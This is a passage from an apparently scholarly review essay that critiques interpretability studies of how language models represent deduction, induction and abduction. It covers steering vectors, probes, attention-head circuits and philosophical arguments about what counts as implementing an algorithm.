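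If each vector contained one kind of reasoning, it should help most with that kind. Testing this would require trying every vector on every mode, which would give nine results, but Wang and Lei report only the three in which the vector and the mode match. They also tried all three vectors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama scored 76.26 without steering. The deduction vector raised this to 78.31, the induction vector to 77.75 and the abduction vector to 78.24. The gains may be similar because all three vectors do something generally useful, such as making the model explain itself more carefully. This explanation is simpler than the other possibility, that school mathematics uses all three modes about equally.

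Neither the paper nor its appendices compare the vectors with random directions of the same length. This matters because accuracy can improve for a trivial reason. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of the prompt, they got about three-quarters of the improvement. Wang and Lei steer at a middle layer, where vectors can have more complicated effects, so their gains may not have such a simple cause, but it's hard to tell without a control.

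### Making the vectors more alike

Wang and Lei expected the three modes to support one another, as they do in people, so they retrained the probes with two extra terms:

$$L_{\text{com}} = -\sum_{r \neq s} \cos(\theta_r, \theta_s), \qquad L_{\text{sub}} = \sum_r \lVert (I - U_r U_r^T)\,\theta_r \rVert^2$$

Training minimises both terms. The first is smaller when the vectors point in similar directions. The second penalises the part of each vector that lies outside a subspace for its mode. Wang and Lei built the subspace by using a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in successful answers than in failed ones. $U_r$ holds up to 3,000 perpendicular directions that represent those features.

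A subspace of 3,000 dimensions is not very specific in a space of 4,096. Any two such subspaces must share at least 1,904 dimensions, and all three must share at least 808. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 dimensions, so with the same setting the subspace could be the entire space, and the second term would have no effect.

The refined vectors raised every score further, usually by 1 to 4 points for deduction and abduction and by about 1 point or less for induction. Wang and Lei take this to mean that the modes share complementary knowledge. The result also weakens their case that the original vectors were separate for a good reason, since making them more alike improved scores for all three modes.

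The method's results depend on which terms the vector includes. With only one of the two extra terms, Llama's deduction score was 53.7 or 51.9, lower than the 55.2 with neither. Differences this large between versions of the same vector are a reason to be cautious about a 6-point gain over no steering.

### A perfect probe

Wang and Lei compare good and bad answers within each mode, while Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compare the modes with one another in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each mode, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science exam questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, the two-option task built on ART, for abduction. The model answered 86 per cent of the 750 problems correctly.

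The researchers read the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. By layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the reasoning mode of new problems with 100 per cent accuracy. On its own, this result might suggest that the model prepares differently for each kind of inference.

However, a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100 per cent. This was inevitable because the dataset labels match the reasoning labels exactly. For example, all LogiQA problems, and no others, are labelled as deduction. The datasets differ in topic, vocabulary and number of options, and the probe could use any of these to tell them apart. ARC is also a doubtful example of induction, since science questions often ask for known facts and seldom give examples from which to infer a rule. Sahoo and colleagues argue that such imperfect labels support their case. If the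 probe can perfectly identify "induction" in questions that may not require induction, it is probably detecting something else.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the effects of format to find out what the probe was using. They predicted each activation from the dataset it came from, the number of options and the length of the response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance for three modes. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

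The conclusion doesn't follow, because subtracting what the dataset predicts also removes the mode. Suppose one number in the activations were 1 for every deduction problem and 0 for all others. The name of the dataset would predict this number exactly, so subtracting the prediction would leave 0 everywhere. The probe would fall to chance even though the model had represented deduction perfectly. The probe for the dataset fell to 33.5 per cent too, although the datasets differ.

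Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove information about reasoning along with the format. They suggest removing only the number of options and the length of the response, but leave this to future work. That probably wouldn't settle the question either. When they restricted the test to LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe still told them apart almost perfectly, possibly by their vocabulary or topic.

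One of their smaller results also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options identified the mode 33.3 per cent of the time. Since only αNLI has two options, such a classifier should identify the mode of all the abduction problems and half of the others, or about 67 per cent overall.

### Similar answers and random pushes

Sahoo and colleagues have two further arguments that the model uses the same strategy for all three modes. For the first, they used the model's last-layer activations to compare each of its written answers with short descriptions of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and assigned the answer to the most similar description. The assigned mode matched the intended one 42.5 per cent of the time. They call this only slightly above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, but with several hundred answers the difference is too large to be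 luck. It might reflect a difference in strategy or just in topic. The low figure might also only mean that the similarity between a description and an answer is a poor measure of reasoning.

The second argument is a steering experiment that includes the control missing from Wang and Lei's. Sahoo and colleagues took problems that the model had answered wrongly and steered it from one mode's average activation towards another's. This corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives

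$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

so the difference is not statistically significant.

The experiment used at most 15 problems, too few to find much. At that size, a score of 40 per cent is at most six correct answers, and reliably distinguishing 40.0 from 31.7 per cent would take roughly 500 problems in each condition. With only 20 random directions, the lowest possible value of $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real direction would have had to outperform every random one to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. It is also unclear why moving towards another mode should correct an answer, even if the modes do have separate representations.

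Steering in random directions corrected nearly a third of the wrong answers, so comparing steering only with no steering can be misleading. Random steering might also spoil right answers, but the experiment did not include any.

The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Wang and Lei found vectors that improve scores but did not show that each vector is specific to its mode. Sahoo and colleagues showed that a probe's perfect accuracy is poor evidence for separate modes when each mode has its own dataset. They did not show that the model lacks separate representations, although their title suggests that it does.

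The studies also read the activations at different points, one throughout the answer and the other before it began. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that this choice alone substantially changes how well steering works, and that the strongest vectors come from activations read when the model is about to produce or continue the target behaviour. At the end of a prompt, a model that will reason step by step may have done little more than identify the type of question.

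### Words and symbols for the same proof

*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) studies only deduction. It uses two versions of each proof with the same content, one in English and one in logical symbols. For example, "All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird. Therefore, Tweety can fly" becomes a rule, a fact and a conclusion in formal notation. If a model represents the logic of a proof separately from its wording, both versions should share that representation.

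They averaged the activations over each proof and used canonical correlation analysis to compare the two versions. This method looks for a direction in the English activations and a direction in the symbolic ones such that a proof with a high value along the first also has a high value along the second. They kept 32 directions from the English side, which together form the "logical subspace". To steer the model, they enlarged the part of each activation $h$ that lies in this subspace:

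$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,\frac{P h}{\lVert P h \rVert}\,\lVert h \rVert$$

where $P h$ is the part inside the subspace and $\lambda$ is the strength.

Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of five models and four deduction tests, by 1.6 to 11.0 points. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial puzzles about invented categories, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent. A majority vote over three sampled answers reached 79.0 per cent but used three times as much computing.

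Fang and colleagues also tried random directions with this model and test. These gave no consistent improvement and often reduced accuracy. Reversing the real direction reduced it sharply. The same subspace improved results on two sets of logic exam questions but barely changed accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (65.0 per cent compared with 65.2). These results are better evidence than Wang and Lei's that the vectors have a specific effect.

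It is less clear that the directions contain logic. The subspace responded most strongly to the names of individuals and categories, and less to words such as "not" and "all". The method may explain this, because canonical correlation analysis finds what varies from proof to proof in both versions, and subject matter varies most obviously. A procedure that the model used in exactly the same way for every proof would not vary, so the analysis could not find it.

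Part of the gain may also come from helping the model finish its reasoning. On PrOntoQA, steering shortened Llama's previously wrong chains of thought by almost ten steps on average. In one example, the unsteered model found the key fact and then kept repeating that it could not conclude anything, while the steered model stated the conclusion and stopped. Fang and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had not reached an answer after 1,024 tokens, so ending these loops would raise the score even if the model's logic did not improve. Since all their problems are deductive, the results can't show whether the same subspace would help with induction or abduction.

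### The same content in all three modes

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) separated an argument's validity from the truth of its conclusion, since the two usually occur together. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about categories, covering all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments and true or false conclusions. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. When Qwen3-14B answered without writing out its reasoning, it recognised as valid 97 per cent of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61 per cent of those with false ones.

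The models' activations also mixed validity with truth. In the two models Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely, the vectors for "valid" and "true" had a cosine between 0.48 and 0.64. The vectors for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, used as controls, had cosines with "valid" between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the vector for "true" could also change a model's verdict on whether an argument was valid. Some of the overlap may come from the similar meanings of the answer words "valid" and "true", because the activations were read just before the model gave its verdict. Still, the controls provide a baseline for judging the cosines, which Wang and Lei's comparison lacks.

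The same approach could settle whether the three reasoning modes have separate directions. The problems would need the same content and format in every mode. Peirce's beans can supply all three from a single text:

*Every bean in bag A is white. Handful 1 came from bag A. Handful 2 is white. Handfuls 3 and 4 came from bag B and are black.*

Only the question changes. Each type of question also has a version whose answer the model only has to look up in the text.

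| Question | Answer requires inference | Answer is in the text |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is this handful? | Handful 1: white (deduction) | Handful 2: white |
| Which bag did this handful come from? | Handful 2: probably bag A (abduction) | Handful 1: bag A |
| What colour are the beans in this bag? | Bag B: probably black (induction) | Bag A: white |

A probe that could tell the three inference questions apart might only be detecting the words "which bag", in which case it would do equally well on the three lookup questions. For each mode, the experimenter would subtract the average activation for the lookup questions from the average for the inference questions. This removes the effects of the text and the wording, as long as the names, colours and order of the sentences vary from problem to problem. The remaining vector represents the difference between inferring an answer and looking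 it up.

The next step would be to repeat this with other topics, such as symptoms and diseases, and with invented words. If the modes have separate directions, the deduction vector from the bean examples should resemble the deduction vector from medicine more than it resembles the abduction vector from the bean examples. If all the vectors are about equally similar, the model may have one direction for inference in general. If none are similar, the directions probably depend on the topic.

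Finally, the experimenter would test each steering vector on every mode, using several hundred problems and, for comparison, many random directions of the same length. Adding the abduction vector should help with abduction more than with deduction or induction, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The problems would also have to be equally difficult in each mode, because otherwise a vector might represent difficulty rather than the mode of reasoning. This is a concern because *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones. Even a well-designed experiment could miss modes that the model represents non-linearly or at a layer nobody examined.

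No published study appears to have done this with activations for all three modes, although much of the material needed for one exists. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* describes a program that can generate any inductive or abductive question expressible in first-order logic. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) gives examples of deduction and induction that replace names with random strings, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the topic. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses part of UniADILR, a dataset that covers all three modes.

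Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) compared the three modes in *An Incomplete Loop*, using models' answers rather than their activations. They gave four models the same learning problems, in arithmetic and translation, in three forms. The model either followed a written rule, worked from examples, or wrote down a rule inferred from examples before using it. They call these deduction, induction and abduction, though inferring a general rule from examples is induction in Peirce's scheme. Ability in one form often did not come with ability in another. Models sometimes learned well from examples without being able to explain the rule they used, and sometimes inferred a useful rule but could not learn from one written by a person.

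In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar difference inside models. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and presented each one either as an instruction or as a list of examples. For each form, they identified the 20 attention heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer, then summed the heads' average outputs into a steering vector. Both kinds of vector could make a model perform the task without any instruction or examples. But the two sets of 20 heads had only 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B, and 7 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

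If following an instruction counts as deduction and following examples counts as induction, this is the best evidence so far that a model handles two of the modes differently when the content is the same. However, an instruction is a sentence and the examples are a list of pairs, so the heads may specialise in reading one format or the other. The tasks are also so simple that the model may only need to recognise which task it has been given.

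## Circuits for inference traced in trained models

Davidson and colleagues built their steering vectors from a few attention heads. Circuit tracing takes this approach further by looking for a circuit, a small set of model components, usually attention heads, that carry out a task together. Researchers identify a circuit by changing components' outputs and observing how the model's answer changes.

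### Patching and ablation

Researchers intervene on a model's components in two main ways. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and insert a component's output from one run into the other. In ablation, they remove a component's output, usually by replacing it with zero or with its average over many prompts.

Suppose a model reads "Bag A holds white beans and bag B holds black beans. This handful came from bag A, so it is". Two attention heads each output 1 if the handful came from bag A and −1 if it came from bag B. Later layers multiply the first head's output by 3, which gives the score for "white" minus the score for "black". Nothing uses the second head's output. A linear probe could read the bag perfectly from either head, but interventions distinguish them:

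| Intervention | Score for "white" minus score for "black" |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Patch the first head with its output for bag B | −3 |
| Patch the second head with its output for bag B | 3 |
| Ablate the first head (set it to 0) | 0 |
| Ablate the second head (set it to 0) | 3 |

Each altered run differs from the original in only one component, so any change in the answer must come from that component. A probe shows only that the activation varies with the bag, so it can't provide this kind of evidence.

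*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) notes that patching can show that some heads carry enough information to change a model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on them. The paper therefore also ablates the heads it finds, with random heads as a control, since damage to any part of a model might lower its accuracy. Ablation can miss a component that has a backup. If the later layers in the example could use either head, removing one would change nothing.

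### One step of deduction

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, used these methods on puzzles such as this one:

*A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?*

After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". Hong and colleagues studied how the model chooses the first letter, because it has to find the right rule and fact before writing it. Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof for about 83 per cent of the "or" puzzles.

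Changing the question from C to E means that the proof should start with D. Hong and colleagues patched heads between the two versions and found a circuit of 13 heads in four groups. To test it, they left those heads alone and replaced every other head's output with its output from the other version. A score of 1 means that the model favors the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means that it favors the other version's letter just as strongly. The whole circuit scored 0.94. The table shows what a typical head in each group attends to and how the circuit scored without that group.

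| Group | Heads | Main target of attention | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | The conclusion of the rule in question (over 85% of attention) | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | The letter in the question, whose activation now includes the rule (about 50%) | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | The sentence that states the relevant fact (about 60%) | 0.17 |
| Decision | 2 | The letter to write (about 80%) | −1.11 |

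A more specific test supports the description of the first group of heads. Swapping the order of the two rules in the text doesn't change the answer. But when Hong and colleagues replaced these heads' keys with those from the swapped text, the model's preference for the right letter dropped. This is expected if the heads find a rule by matching keys, since the replaced keys direct them to the wrong place.

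Gemma's circuit starts from C, finds the rule that concludes C, and then checks the facts about A and B. In matrix terms, it selects the row for C and uses only the facts in that row. Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, deriving everything it can from the facts, whether or not anyone has asked about it.

Hong and colleagues call this "lazy" reasoning, because the circuit does little until the question appears. Comparing C with E cannot test this, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The activations before the question are therefore identical in both versions, and patching them has no effect. Swapping the truth values of the facts is a better test because it changes the text before the question. The fact-processing heads, which act after the question, still had the strongest effect.

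The larger Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups, plus some heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Patching these heads from a puzzle with the other word strongly affected the answer. Some of the model's fact-processing heads also influence the output without going through the decision heads. Small transformers trained only on these puzzles were nearly always right but mixed the steps together.

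Experiments on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models suggest a less compact mechanism. The problems cover eleven laws of propositional logic, with prompts such as "A is true, B is false, (not A or not B) is". The facts matter most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the final token in the late layers. Information about each part of the prompt collects at the end of that part, for example at the closing bracket, and the late layers sometimes return to the original facts. The heads fall into three types:

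- splitting heads, which attend to the commas between parts
- transmission heads, which gather information within a part
- fact-retrieval heads, which attend to the words "true" and "false".

In Qwen3-8B, 370 of the 1,152 heads belong to these types, too many to call a small circuit. Removing the top heads of each type sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen3 models, while removing moderate numbers of random heads left it close to normal. The result was less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 64 per cent of the problems correctly before any heads were removed, compared with about half for guessing.

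### Deduction over several steps

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) traced longer proofs in Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen3 models and Microsoft's phi-4. (This Nguyen and this Inoue are not the ones who developed the program-matrix methods.) The problems consist of facts and Horn rules about letters. Worked examples in the prompt show how to write out forward chaining, in which the model keeps a list of known statements, picks premises from it, names a rule by number and adds the conclusion.

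At each step, the model must choose which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the circuit at these points because the models were least confident there. In one problem, O and M are facts, Rule 2 is "if O then U", Rule 5 is "if M then N", and the question is about N. The model first applies Rule 2 to O. If Rule 2 is changed to "if P then U", O is no longer useful, and the model should start with M and Rule 5 instead. Patching between the two versions identifies the heads that read the changed rule and the heads that act on it.

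In Llama, a single head had an average effect of more than 30 per cent on the choice of rule. The size of this effect is less surprising given that the model has already written the premise by this point and only has to find a rule that contains it.

Nguyen and colleagues then ablated the top heads for all three decisions, about 3 per cent of all heads. On the letter problems, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Ablating a random 3 per cent of heads did much less damage. It did even less than ablating the 1 per cent responsible for a single decision.

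The same heads also mattered on two established tests. Without them, phi-4 scored close to chance, with 44.6 per cent on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2 per cent on ProofWriter, which has three. The models still wrote in the right format, but their reasoning was wrong. This is some evidence that the heads are used for more than one kind of content. However, the prompts for both tests used the same notation as the letter problems, so the heads may be specialised in following that notation.

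These heads may also be useful for much more than deduction. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one decision did about as much damage as removing random heads, but removing the heads for all three decisions did substantially more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models use deduction heads even for general knowledge. But the heads might just find information in the prompt, which is useful for many tasks, including deduction. Removing them while the model copies facts from a list, in the same notation but with nothing to deduce, would help distinguish these explanations.

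### Induction heads and induction

The name "induction head" is misleading for readers of Peirce, because it refers to a copying circuit. If a text mentions "Mr Okafor" and later reaches "Mr" again, an induction head finds the first "Mr" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. The simplest version of the circuit uses two heads. The first adds the identity of the previous token to each token's activation. The second compares the current token $i$ with those additions, attends to a position $j$ if token $j-1$ is the same as token $i$, and copies token $j$.

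An induction head can copy after a single earlier occurrence, and it doesn't produce the general rule that Peirce's induction requires. It is closest to Hume's inference about the next piece of bread, made after eating only one piece.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found heads that come closer to real induction. They gave Llama3-70B groups of three random words that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat pen cat" and "sun hat sun", for example, the model should complete "dog box" with "dog". It was right 95 per cent of the time. Copying what followed "box" earlier would not work, because "box" has not appeared before. The model appears to solve the task in three stages:

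1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and mark its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the third word of each example and predict the role of the missing word.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished group and copy it.

Yang and colleagues separated a word's role from its identity by comparing examples like "cat pen cat" and "pen cat cat". The third word is "cat" in both, but it repeats the first word in one and the second in the other. Patching the abstraction heads' outputs at this word moved the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Since the word was the same, the heads must have carried information about its role.

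Ablation gave a similarly clear result. As Yang and colleagues removed the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. For comparison, they removed the heads with the lowest patching scores in the same layers, and had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect. This control is weaker than removing random heads, because these heads were chosen as the least relevant. The ablation also used only 20 prompts.

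Symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores, but 0.82 with a measure of how much each head contributes to a "function vector", the type of steering vector that Davidson and colleagues built from examples. In this task, such a vector may therefore largely represent the role of the next word.

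The three stages take the model from particular cases to a pattern that it can apply to new words, which is at least a simple form of induction. The outputs of the first two types of head still contain traces of the particular words, though, and the pattern is only a choice between two places to copy from. Both examples always follow the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show what the heads do when the evidence conflicts. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that small models trained from scratch finished the task differently. These models also formed symbol abstraction heads, but then rotated the activations instead of using symbolic induction heads.

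### The missing circuit for abduction

No one appears to have done a comparable circuit study of abduction. Salimi and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to February 2026, recommend looking for the circuits that distinguish abduction from other kinds of inference.

Gemma's deduction circuit would be a good place to start looking for an abduction circuit, because abduction also needs its first steps. To explain C, a model has to find a rule that concludes C and then look at the rule's conditions, as the transposed program matrix does. Deduction then looks for a condition that the facts establish, while abduction looks for one that they do not settle.

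A small change to Hong and colleagues' puzzles would test this. The rules would stay the same, but the facts would be "C is true" and "B is false", and the model would be asked what might explain C. The answer is A, which doesn't follow from the premises, since C might be true for some other reason. If ablating the rule-locating heads reduced accuracy on both deductive and abductive puzzles, and ablating the fact-processing heads reduced it only on deductive ones, then deduction and abduction would share a method of finding rules but differ in how they use them. The experiment would not test ranking several explanations or inventing new ones.

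### A proof as a path through activation space

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, studied the sequence of activations over a whole proof instead of individual heads. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in four languages, so that the content changed but the logical form stayed the same.

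Smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families then read these texts. For each step, Zhou and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over the step's tokens, which gives one point. The points for a whole argument form a path, and they compared three properties of the paths:

- position, the points themselves
- "velocity", the difference between one point and the next
- curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points.

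The table shows the average similarity between paths for Qwen3-0.6B, measured by cosine for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature. The other five models gave similar results.

| Property | Same logical form | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, with the steps in random order | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

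The language of the text largely determines where the points are. The changes from step to step are more similar between arguments with the same logical form, even across topics and languages, but this similarity disappears when the steps are shuffled.

Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as showing that reasoning is a smooth flow, that logic controls its velocity, and that models have internalised logic beyond the surface of the text. Their experiments do not test whether the flow is smooth, since a smooth curve can pass through any finite sequence of points. The models also read reasoning written by GPT-5 instead of producing their own, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't relate their measures to answer accuracy.

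The similarity might also come from something simpler than logic. All versions of an argument have the same sequence of sentence types. If the third step is a short fact and the fourth a long conditional in English, the same is probably true in German. Curvature is sensitive to these differences between steps because it depends on distance as well as direction. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a curvature of about 1.41, and doubling all the distances halves it. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the logic and the order of sentence types, so it can't show which one produces the similarity. A better control would keep the form of every sentence but change some letters or names so that the conclusions no longer follow. If the paths stayed equally similar, the similarity would not depend on validity.

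Zhou and colleagues also made no interventions, so their results, like a probe's, don't show that a model uses the shape of the path. Their dataset contains only deductions, so they didn't test whether abduction or induction would produce a different kind of path.

### What the circuits share with the algebra of logic

A program matrix uses the same column for a rule's condition and the fact that matches it, so no matching step is needed, but in a text they are separate tokens that a model has to match. Most of the heads in the deduction circuits either match these tokens or move the result to the position where it is used. Zhang and colleagues' hand-set weights also use attention for matching, so the trained models resemble the construction in this respect.

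There is much less evidence for the other half of the algebra, in which a feed-forward layer adds up the conditions and applies a threshold. Hong and colleagues found that feed-forward layers, apart from the first, had little effect on Gemma-2-9B's choice of letter. But they tested this model only on "or" puzzles, where attention can handle the "or" by finding one true condition. Nguyen and colleagues examined only attention heads.

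A model might also compute "and" without addition. If the puzzles state whether each condition is true or false, the model can check for a false one and conclude "true" if there is none. Hong and colleagues' proofs may encourage this, because when one of two conditions is false, the shortest proof mentions only the false one.

A rule with three conditions could distinguish the methods. In a program matrix, one, two and three true conditions give ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and only 1 passes the threshold. An experimenter could change the facts one at a time and look for a direction along which the activations rise in equal steps, then patch along that direction to see whether the answer changes only near the highest value. If the model instead searches for a false condition, the number of true conditions should make little difference until all three are true.

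It is also unclear how far any of these circuits generalises beyond the template it was traced on. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads later in the same proof, and all three models that Hong and colleagues studied have the same four groups of heads. But every puzzle was about letters and had the same two kinds of rule. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B recognised valid arguments less often when their conclusions were false. A circuit traced only on letters can't explain this result, because "C is true" is neither plausible nor implausible when C has no meaning.

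## What a match between arithmetic and logic proves

Hong and colleagues' circuit in Gemma picks out a rule and then a relevant fact, which looks like a step of deduction. The match would mean little if a model that only looked up answers could be described in the same way. A simple argument shows that, as long as the description only has to be arithmetic, it could:

1. Any test of a model covers a finite number of inputs, so the results fit into a finite table of inputs and outputs.
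2. Arithmetic can reproduce any finite table.
3. Applying a rule and looking up stored answers can produce the same table.
4. Both procedures therefore have an arithmetic form.
5. So the existence of an arithmetic form does not show which of them a model uses.

The second premise is easy to prove for inputs that are 0 or 1. For each row of the truth table with the answer 1, we add the inputs that are 1 in that row, subtract the other inputs, subtract one less than the number of inputs that are 1 in that row, and apply ReLU. The result is 1 for that row and 0 for any other. The sum of these results reproduces the table.

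Suppose a burglar alarm should sound if the door is open ($d$) and the system is on ($s$), whether or not it is night ($n$). One alarm computes this rule as $\mathrm{ReLU}(d + s - 1)$. An engineer tests it only during the day. A second alarm stores the only test whose answer was 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(d + s - n - 1)$.

| Door open | System on | Night | Rule | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
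| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (not tested) | 1 | 0 |

The two alarms give the same output on all four tests, and both compute a weighted sum followed by ReLU, but the second would not go off for a burglar at night.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that models look up their answers. Lookup becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs, of which only the door and the system matter, a complete table has 262,144 rows with the answer 1, while the rule still needs one sum. Maltoni and Ferrara's small transformer solved nearly all the new puzzles after training on a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it can't have stored the answers. It could still have used a shortcut, as their earlier model did when it counted letters.

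### A different matrix for every prompt

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows that, for any single prompt, multiplying the token embeddings by matrices and adding the results reproduces a language model's output almost exactly, with no nonlinear steps. This arithmetic form looks much more impressive than a stored table.

The method works because every operation in these models multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. In attention, for example, the weights depend on the prompt, but once they are known, the output is just a weighted average. Golden runs the model on a prompt and freezes the attention weights at the values they took, along with the nonlinear parts of the feed-forward layers and the normalisation. Everything that remains is linear and combines into one matrix for each token:

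$$y = \sum_i J_i(x)\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $y$ is the final activation, from which the model predicts the next token. The relative error was below $10^{-13}$ for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, includes a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

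But $J_i(x)$ depends on the whole prompt, so Golden has to recompute the matrices for every new sequence, and even a small change to the embeddings makes them very different. Squaring a number is "linear" in the same sense. Squaring 3 multiplies it by 3 and squaring 5 multiplies it by 5, so squaring any one number is the same as multiplying it by a constant, but you have to know the number to find the constant.

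For any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output vector $y$, the matrix $y x^T / (x^T x)$ turns $x$ into $y$. Every answer a model gives can therefore be described as a matrix operation, whether it came from reasoning, recall or guessing. A program matrix is informative because the same matrix gives the right output for every set of facts.

Golden's matrices contain more information than this trivial one because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". Golden also computed matrices for "The Golden Gate" and applied them to unrelated prompts, which made models mention the Golden Gate Bridge. But the method is less suited to studying inference, because Gemma's circuit finds the relevant rule through its attention weights, which Golden freezes. The matrices reflect which rule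 the model attended to, but not how it would have chosen a different rule for a different question.

### Whether a rock can run a program

Philosophers have had the same argument about physical objects. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990. In his best-known example, which the philosopher Shagrir cites, the wall behind Searle implements the word processor WordStar.

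Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof. Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Putnam defines "a" as any state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "b" as any state it is in during the other three. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's alternation between A and B.

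Chalmers replies that this reproduces only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the rock had been in state "a" on a slightly warmer day, it would still have had to move to "b", and the proof doesn't guarantee that. An automaton may also have rules for states that never came up, such as "from C, go to D", and the rock would need states that follow those rules too.

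Chalmers shows that this requirement is weak, since any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every automaton without inputs. Each dial setting stands for a different starting state, the clock supplies the steps, and one can label the combinations to fit any set of rules. Chalmers therefore ties implementation to a richer class of automata, for which the requirement is much harder to meet. In the rejoinder *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defends only the weaker claim that every open physical system implements, over a finite period, the trace of an automaton running its program.

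Golden's matrices for one prompt are close to a trace, and so are the alarm's four daytime tests. A trace is not enough to show that a language model applies a rule, because that claim also implies something about prompts the model has not received and activations it would not normally have. Activation patching can directly test how the model behaves with such activations.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

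Patching alone does not solve the problem, because researchers also have to decide which part of the activations corresponds to which step of an algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to such a mapping. Researchers usually train this mapping. They replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds, say, "the door is open" with the value that part has on another input, and adjust the mapping until the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts.

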